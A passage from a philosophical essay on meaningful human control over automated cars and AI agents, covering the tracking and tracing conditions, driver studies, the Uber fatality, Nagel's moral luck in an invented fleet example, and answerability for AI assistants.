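Kozlovski asked that the theory include a way to handle such choices and suggested several. Software could detect an open choice and refer it to a person. Designers could build in a method for settling it, either by making a vague standard precise or by committing to one option. Some systems might also meet the tracing condition without relying on reasons. Referring the choice to a person is more practical in a hiring office than in a moving car. In the cyclist case, it would be better for a regulator to set a minimum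 passing gap beforehand, because other people could then ask the regulator to defend it.

### What Tesla drivers reported

There is some evidence on how well cars track their own drivers' reasons. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed 99 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, both level 2 systems. The interviewers had recruited 103 people through social media and spoken to them over Zoom, but four of the interviews were unsuitable for analysis.

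A program searched the transcripts for mentions of accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane, and kept those with a word about safety or trust close by. The researchers then judged whether the car had met the driver's expectations in each case, such as a smooth lane change. This was their measure of tracking. The counts for the four driving tasks add up as follows:

| Driver's attitude | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
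|---|---:|---:|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the system | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Tracking and feeling safe match closely, partly because the researchers took both judgments from the same remarks. A driver who complains of an unsafe lane change is usually also complaining that the car did not do what they wanted.

The 13 cases in which drivers felt safe without tracking are more informative. Some drivers felt safe even when the car braked too suddenly or too late, because they were ready to override it. Another driver said the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but proved to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers classed this as a failure of tracking because the driver had not expected the lane change. On Veluwenkamp's reading, tracking succeeded, assuming the driver wanted to save time, because the lane was in fact faster.

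The interviews cannot show whether the cars tracked the right reasons overall. Suryana and colleagues considered only the driver's reasons, so a car that satisfied its driver could score well even if it frightened a cyclist. They also did not measure tracing, and they had no recordings of the cars' movements to check whether manoeuvres that felt safe were actually safe.

### The safety driver

In March 2018 an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. A human safety driver was in the car. Kozlovski listed the others who might share responsibility: the car's designers, its software engineers, the legislators who approved such cars for public roads, and Uber itself.

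A company can name its safety driver as the responsible person, but that does not give the driver any ability to prevent a crash. Kozlovski took the tracing condition to require that the driver have physical and mental training for the role, and a system that makes it technically possible to act on the responsibility. A driver who has both but fails to watch the road can be at fault in the ordinary way. Without them, the driver is in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", where people take the blame for something they could not control.

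Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, described a method for finding such weaknesses before a crash. Assessors score each person on a six-point scale for four things: operational control, involvement, ability to understand and use the system, and awareness of moral responsibility for it. For each of the four, they keep the highest score anyone received. They then go down the list and lower any score that is higher than the one before it to match.

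The method, taken literally, can miss a gap. Suppose the first two items score 5. An engineer scores 5 for understanding the system and 2 for moral awareness, while a safety driver scores 2 and 5. The highest score on each item is 5, so the final score is 5. But neither person has both kinds of understanding, so the tracing condition fails. If the assessors used both scores from the same person, the final score would be 2.

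The 2018 guideline on training assumes that people can learn to supervise a car. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also reported a focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners, who doubted this. The examiners observed that nobody takes responsibility for making sure buyers understand their car's assistance functions. They did not want monitoring to become a key part of driving or driver training, because it takes extensive practice and personal qualities that not everyone has. The group was small, but psychologists have long known that people are poor at monitoring machines for long periods. If the examiners are right, a new licence will not be enough, and engineers will have to design cars that demand less vigilance.

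### A failure in the simulator

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translated the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for:

- The designers define the situations in which the system may operate, including the moral limits on its use, and the system stays within them.
- People and the machine have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
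- People have the ability and authority they need to act on their responsibility.
- The machine's actions are linked to decisions by people who know that they are morally responsible, and others can trace those links afterwards.

A car that warns its driver at the last second lacks the third property, because the driver has the authority to steer but no time to use it.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving experiment based on these properties. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove repeatedly along 1.4 kilometres of a two-lane rural road, overtaking slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. The simulated car stayed at 50 kilometres per hour, so the drivers controlled only the steering.

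After one manual run, each driver completed eight automated runs, four in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel what the automation is doing and correct it continuously. In traded control, the driver takes full control by pushing the wheel firmly enough, and the automation resumes after the driver has eased off for more than a second. In every automated run, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

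Drivers reacted faster under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They also used less maximum force and did not come as close to a collision. Some of the difference in reaction time may be due to how it was measured, because the researchers used a different signal in each mode to detect a driver's response.

After each run, the drivers rated statements about control, understanding, cooperation and responsibility from 1 to 10. An exploratory analysis suggested that shared control gave them a stronger sense of control and cooperation. The researchers had also predicted 15 relationships between the drivers' behaviour and their ratings, but the data confirmed only one. Drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation pushed against each other more. Another was significant in the opposite direction to the prediction, as drivers who reacted more slowly tended to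 feel more in control. Asking drivers how much control they feel is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can prevent a crash.

The rating most relevant to tracking was whether the car understood the driver's intentions. But the automation followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to the person at the wheel. Light resistance in the steering can evidently make people feel understood, even if the car has no information about what they intend.

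For tracing, the experiment measured only whether drivers felt responsible, not whether an investigator could trace a crash back to the people whose decisions caused it. The ratings were fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might cause collisions and that they must intervene, which was apparently enough for them to accept responsibility. The study had 24 participants from one university, and George and colleagues presented their results as preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation. They also noted that drivers may accept responsibility even when the system's limitations leave them unable to fulfil it, so a safety driver could give the highest rating for feeling responsible and still not satisfy the tracing condition.

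## Whether outcomes stay within anyone's control

A fleet of automated cars can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions and still kill someone. The cars respond reliably to the right reasons, and the people in charge understand the cars and accept responsibility, but one night a car fails to detect a pedestrian. It is unclear whether anyone controlled that death. The answer matters because, on a principle the philosopher Thomas Nagel examined in *Moral Luck* (1979), people can be morally judged only for what they control.

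### The control principle and four kinds of luck

According to the control principle, people deserve moral judgment only for what depends on factors under their control. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), Dana Nelkin gives the corollary that two people deserve the same judgment if they differ only in things beyond their control. The principle seems right in simple cases. A woman who steps on a stranger's foot seems to deserve blame until we learn that someone pushed her.

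It also conflicts with judgments that people make all the time. Nagel described a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for a death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, for the brakes. His negligence is the same either way, and he has no control over where children run. Nagel called it moral luck when people judge someone for something that depends largely on factors outside that person's control. He described four kinds, which now have standard names:

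- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. A concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power.
- Constitutive luck is luck in a person's temperament, inclinations and abilities.
- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does, which is the old problem of free will.

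Nagel thought the control principle was part of the ordinary idea of moral judgment, but that applying it consistently would leave nothing to judge, because even a person's choices have causes that the person did not choose. He did not conclude that the principle is false, and he offered no solution to the problem.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not cite Nagel in their 2018 paper, and they mentioned luck only as one reason some philosophers deny free will. The compatibilist theory they adapted has to accept causal luck, since it holds people responsible for actions whose causes lie outside their control. But accepting causal luck does not settle whether to accept resultant luck, and Nelkin observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that compatibilists often do not address it.

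Other authors have made part of the connection. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) discusses resultant luck and contrasts his account of control with the 2018 theory. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds on meaningful human control and cites Nagel. The use of Nagel's principle to test the tracking and tracing conditions is original to this analysis, as is the example that follows.

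### A thousand fleets

In an invented case, a thousand operators each run a fleet of automated cars on similar roads, with the same software and equally well-trained staff. All meet both conditions to the same degree. Each fleet drives one million kilometres, and the cars kill one person per 100 million kilometres on average.

Together the fleets drive a billion kilometres, so the expected number of deaths is ten. Each operator has roughly a 1 per cent chance of a death. If the deaths are independent, about 990 operators will have none and about ten will have one. The total will fall between 5 and 15 about 92 per cent of the time.

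The tracking condition does not separate the ten unlucky operators from the rest, because tracking depends on what a system would do across a range of situations. Suppose one of their cars failed to brake because it missed a pedestrian in a dark coat against low sun. Every other car in the thousand fleets would have missed the same pedestrian in the same light. Either that failure breaks the condition and all 1,000 operators are in breach, or it is rare enough to fall within the reliability threshold that the theory allows and none of them are.

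The tracing condition does not distinguish them either, because someone in each company understands the cars equally well and accepts responsibility for them. The ten differ from the others only in where a pedestrian happened to be, which is resultant luck.

Whether this luck affects blame depends on whether the operators did anything wrong. Nagel held that a lorry driver who kills a child entirely without fault will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. He called this feeling "agent-regret", Bernard Williams's term, and did not count the case as moral bad luck. If the 1,000 operators were faultless, nobody is to blame for the ten deaths. That is awkward for a theory meant to prevent responsibility gaps. It does not refute the theory, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered two necessary conditions for control and did not claim that someone would be to blame for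 every death.

Suppose that all 1,000 operators carelessly delayed the same safety update by a week, and that the delay contributed to the deaths. Most people would blame the ten severely and hardly notice the others. Nagel suggested that blame for negligence seems to correspond to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. A faultless driver therefore gets no blame, since the fault is zero. The formula cannot be exact, because under it a negligent driver who harms nobody would also get no blame, and Nagel thought that driver slightly to blame. In the fleet case, all the operators are equally at fault, so blaming the ten more than the others violates the corollary.

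Experiments suggest that people accept the corollary when they can see both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which people who compared two agents differing only in outcome tended to judge them equally blameworthy. People who saw only one story blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. A court that hears about one crash is in the same position as people who saw one story, whereas a regulator with the records of all 1,000 fleets can compare cases.

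In real cases, unlike in invented ones, nobody knows in advance that the operators were equally careful, so it is often reasonable to infer negligence from harm. Suppose one operator in ten is reckless and causes deaths at ten times the rate of the others. After a death, the chance that the operator is reckless rises from 10 per cent to slightly over half. An investigator should therefore look first at the companies whose cars have killed someone. If the investigator finds that a company was as careful as the others, the death gives no further reason to blame it.

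### Guidance control over consequences

Fischer and Ravizza's theory, from which the tracking and tracing conditions derive, does cover outcomes. Their article *The Inevitable* (1992) used puzzle cases to explore responsibility for the consequences of actions, and their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998) set out a test with two stages:

1. The person's bodily movement must come from a mechanism that is their own and responds moderately to reasons.
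2. The process that leads from the movement to the result must be sensitive to the movement. If the same kind of process were at work and the person had moved differently, the result would have been different.

The second stage excludes possible causes that never came into play. Suppose a gunman kills a mayor while an accomplice waits, ready to fire if the gunman hesitates. The gunman could not have prevented the death, because the accomplice would have killed the mayor instead. But the accomplice never acted and is therefore excluded, and without the accomplice the death depends on the gunman's shot. The gunman therefore has guidance control over the death.

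Fischer and Ravizza treated failures to act in a similar way. In one of their cases, a man on a beach decides not to save a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. They concluded that he is not responsible for the child's death, although he can be responsible for not trying. A safety driver looking at a phone is in the same position if even an attentive driver would have braked too late. The driver is at fault for not watching the road but has no guidance control over the death.

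The ten operators pass the test. Each decided for reasons to put the cars on the road, and the pedestrian would have lived if the cars had stayed in the garage. In this sense they had control over the death. The other 990 made the same decision in the same way, but no death followed from it. Guidance control over consequences links a particular operator to a particular death, but luck determines which operators. Blaming the ten more than the rest because of that link would violate the corollary. The link is also not enough for blame by itself, since responsibility requires knowledge as well as control.

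### Control over an order

Himmelreich defended a more demanding kind of control, which he called robust tracking control. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if the person can give an order for which two conditionals hold:

- If the person gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the person did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

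Himmelreich's view, like the 2018 theory, draws on Nozick's account of knowledge. But Himmelreich wanted the outcome to vary with the order, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted the machine's behaviour to vary with moral reasons. A commander who sends a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time has control in Himmelreich's sense, because the compound is bombed if and only if the commander gives the order.

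The harder case is a weapon that patrols a large region, out of contact, with orders to attack legitimate targets, and bombs one. The commander lacks robust control over that bombing, because in a similar situation the same order could have led the weapon to a different target or to none. But Himmelreich argued that the commander does control a "probabilistic outcome", namely that the weapon is deployed and may or may not bomb something. Without the order, there would have been no risk of a bombing.

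This leaves three claims that cannot all be true: the commander lacks control over the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. People who accept resultant moral luck reject the second claim. Himmelreich kept it and rejected the claim that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing, holding the commander responsible for taking a risk instead. He added in a footnote that he was not claiming that outcomes affect how responsible someone is, so his argument does not depend on resultant luck.

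To make this easier to accept, he imagined a killer who uses a machine that picks one of two victims at random. The killer ensures that one of them dies but does not control which, and it would be absurd to excuse the killer for that reason. The example is persuasive, but it differs from most uses of an autonomous system because someone is certain to die. A fleet operator imposes a risk of about 1 per cent, for a purpose most people consider legitimate.

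The probabilistic outcome is also very easy to control. Once launched, the weapon will either bomb something or not, so anyone who controls the launch controls this outcome, even an officer who knows nothing about the weapon. Himmelreich acknowledged that responsibility requires more than control, and he left open how improbable a harm can be and still count as part of the outcome a commander controls.

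Applied to the fleets, the three accounts give these results:

| Kind of control | What must vary with what | Do the ten operators differ from the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | The cars' behaviour with human moral reasons; someone must also understand the cars and accept responsibility | No |
| Guidance control over consequences | The decision with reasons, and the result with the decision | Yes, because a death followed from their decisions |
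| Robust tracking control | The outcome with the order | No, because all of them control a risk and none controls a death |

### Tracing and foresight

A defender of the 2018 theory could reply that tracing was designed for outcomes that nobody controls at the time, such as the drunk driver's crash. Himmelreich counted such theories among those that deny that responsibility requires control over the outcome itself.

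The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised a difficulty for tracing in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). Tracing works for the drunk driver because everyone knows that drinking makes driving dangerous. In one of Vargas's cases, a teenager called Jeff sets out to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular, and he succeeds. Many years later, as a manager, he dismisses employees cruelly and no longer notices his cruelty. His behaviour traces back to his decision as a teenager, but he could hardly have foreseen these employees or this job then.

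If the earlier choice lacked foresight, the person may still be to blame for that ignorance, but only if it traces back to an even earlier choice, which may also have lacked foresight. Unless the person made one of these choices with adequate foresight, there is nothing to blame them for. The same can happen with a machine. An engineer chose the training images three years before the crash and could not have foreseen the dark coat against low sun. A better review might have revealed the problem, but whoever planned the reviews may have had no reason to expect it.

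John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied to Vargas that foresight need not be so specific. The young Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. Himmelreich took a similar view of commanders, who all know that weapons sometimes hit the wrong target. This stops the regress early, but it also makes the foresight less informative, since every carmaker knows that cars kill people. Showing that an engineer should have acted differently usually requires showing that the engineer could have foreseen something more specific, such as trouble with low sun.

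The tracing condition already requires some foresight of a system's effects. The difficulty arises again with people who do not understand those effects but are "in a position to" understand them. Whether they are in that position depends partly on their employer, their training and what other people tell them, all of which can depend on circumstantial luck.

Suppose two safety drivers stop watching the road, and each has a crash that only one of them had the training to prevent. Neither controlled whether the company provided that training. The trained driver seems more to blame, although it was a matter of luck that this driver could have prevented the crash. Carlson and colleagues (2025) argued that such a difference, where people lack control over whether they have control, is a further form of moral luck. Huete Rodríguez (2026) replied in *Moral luck and higher-order control* that their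 case shows inappropriate judging, not luck. That reply seems right about the untrained driver, since it would be a mistake to judge someone for failing to do the impossible, but it does less to remove the luck from the trained driver's position.

### Blame, risk and answerability

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman proposed a way to keep the control principle without denying that outcomes matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he separated the scope of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) from its degree (how much blame the person deserves). The ten careless operators are responsible for more, including deaths, but all 1,000 are equally blameworthy for delaying the update.

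This fits the corollary. A regulator that punishes operators according to their blameworthiness should therefore fine them all the same amount for the delay, whether or not anyone died. The amount is hard to set because a penalty fit for a killing seems too harsh for the 990, while the families of the dead will seem insulted by one fit for a late update.

Zimmerman also applied his reasoning to circumstantial luck. On his view, someone who would freely have committed a murder in other circumstances is as blameworthy as the murderer, even if there is nothing this person is responsible for. A company that never received a licence would then be as blameworthy as the 1,000 operators if it would have delayed the update too. Few people would accept that. But anyone who holds that luck in results should not affect blame, while allowing that luck in circumstances may, must explain the difference.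 Robert Hartman made this point with three would-be murderers. One sneezes before she can pull the trigger, another fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and the last hits her target. Hartman argued that if the sneeze makes the first less blameworthy than the second, the bird should make the second less blameworthy than the last. One can reply that the sneeze makes no difference to blame, which is plausible if the first had already decided to shoot.

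In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp shifted the question from blame to control. They denied that responsibility gaps exist, because in their view some harms are blameless and, where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them the real danger is a "control gap", which arises when a machine does not keep risk to a morally acceptable level. If one death per 100 million kilometres is acceptable, none of the 1,000 operators in the example has a control gap, including the ten, but if it is too many, they all do.

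This is the right standard for deciding whether the cars should be on the road, but a single operator's record can hardly show whether they meet it. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still complete its million kilometres without a death about nine times in ten. To be 95 per cent confident that the death rate is below one per 100 million kilometres, a tester would need about 300 million kilometres without a death. Regulators therefore have to combine the records of many fleets or rely on other evidence, such as near misses. Meeting the standard would show the families only that the risk was acceptable, and they may still want someone to explain why the car did not stop.

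Baum and colleagues addressed that demand with "strict moral answerability". They were writing about AI agents that carry out long series of actions, such as an assistant that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She cannot approve each message without losing the benefit of the assistant. Instead, she tells it in advance what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her, and revises these instructions after reviewing what it has done.

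Suppose the assistant exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, although the head of the group gave it adequate instructions. According to Baum and colleagues, she still owes the people affected an answer. The philosopher David Shoemaker objected that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper with Baum, replied in earlier work that this opportunity can come beforehand, when a person can take precautions against that type of harm. The head of the group may be able to justify or excuse what she did, and she is open to blame only if she can do neither.

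Baum and colleagues accept that their approach redistributes moral luck without removing it. The head of the group is lucky if her instructions happen to cover the problems that arise, and unlucky otherwise. They argue that strict answerability prevents people from treating this bad luck as a fault, because she is answerable however things turn out. Luck affects only whether her answer ends in justification, excuse or blame.

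That last concession matters because the control principle is broken if two people give equally careful instructions and only one of them ends up open to blame. Baum and colleagues could avoid this by insisting that only faults in the instructions can lead to blame, which seems to be what they intend. They also call the remaining luck constitutive, but in Nagel's terms it is mostly circumstantial or resultant, since it concerns which problems came up and not what kind of person wrote the instructions.

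Their claim that answerability holds regardless of outcome is only partly true of the fleets. All 1,000 operators can be asked to justify the risk they took, but only ten owe a family an explanation for a death, and which ten is a matter of luck. This is consistent with the control principle as long as the principle is about blame. Nagel thought it irrational to hold people morally accountable for results as strict liability does in law, but he was writing about judging a person to be bad, which a duty to explain does not involve.

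Ordinary morality seems to accept duties of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Wolf held that there is a virtue in taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what justice demands. A driver who killed a child without fault and felt no need to speak to the parents would lack this virtue. The same could apply to a company, although it may need a rule to make it do what a decent driver would do unprompted. All 1,000 operators could share the cost of compensation by paying into a common fund, since all of them imposed the same risk. But the explanation would still have to come from the operator whose car killed the pedestrian, because only that operator can find out what its staff and its car did that night.
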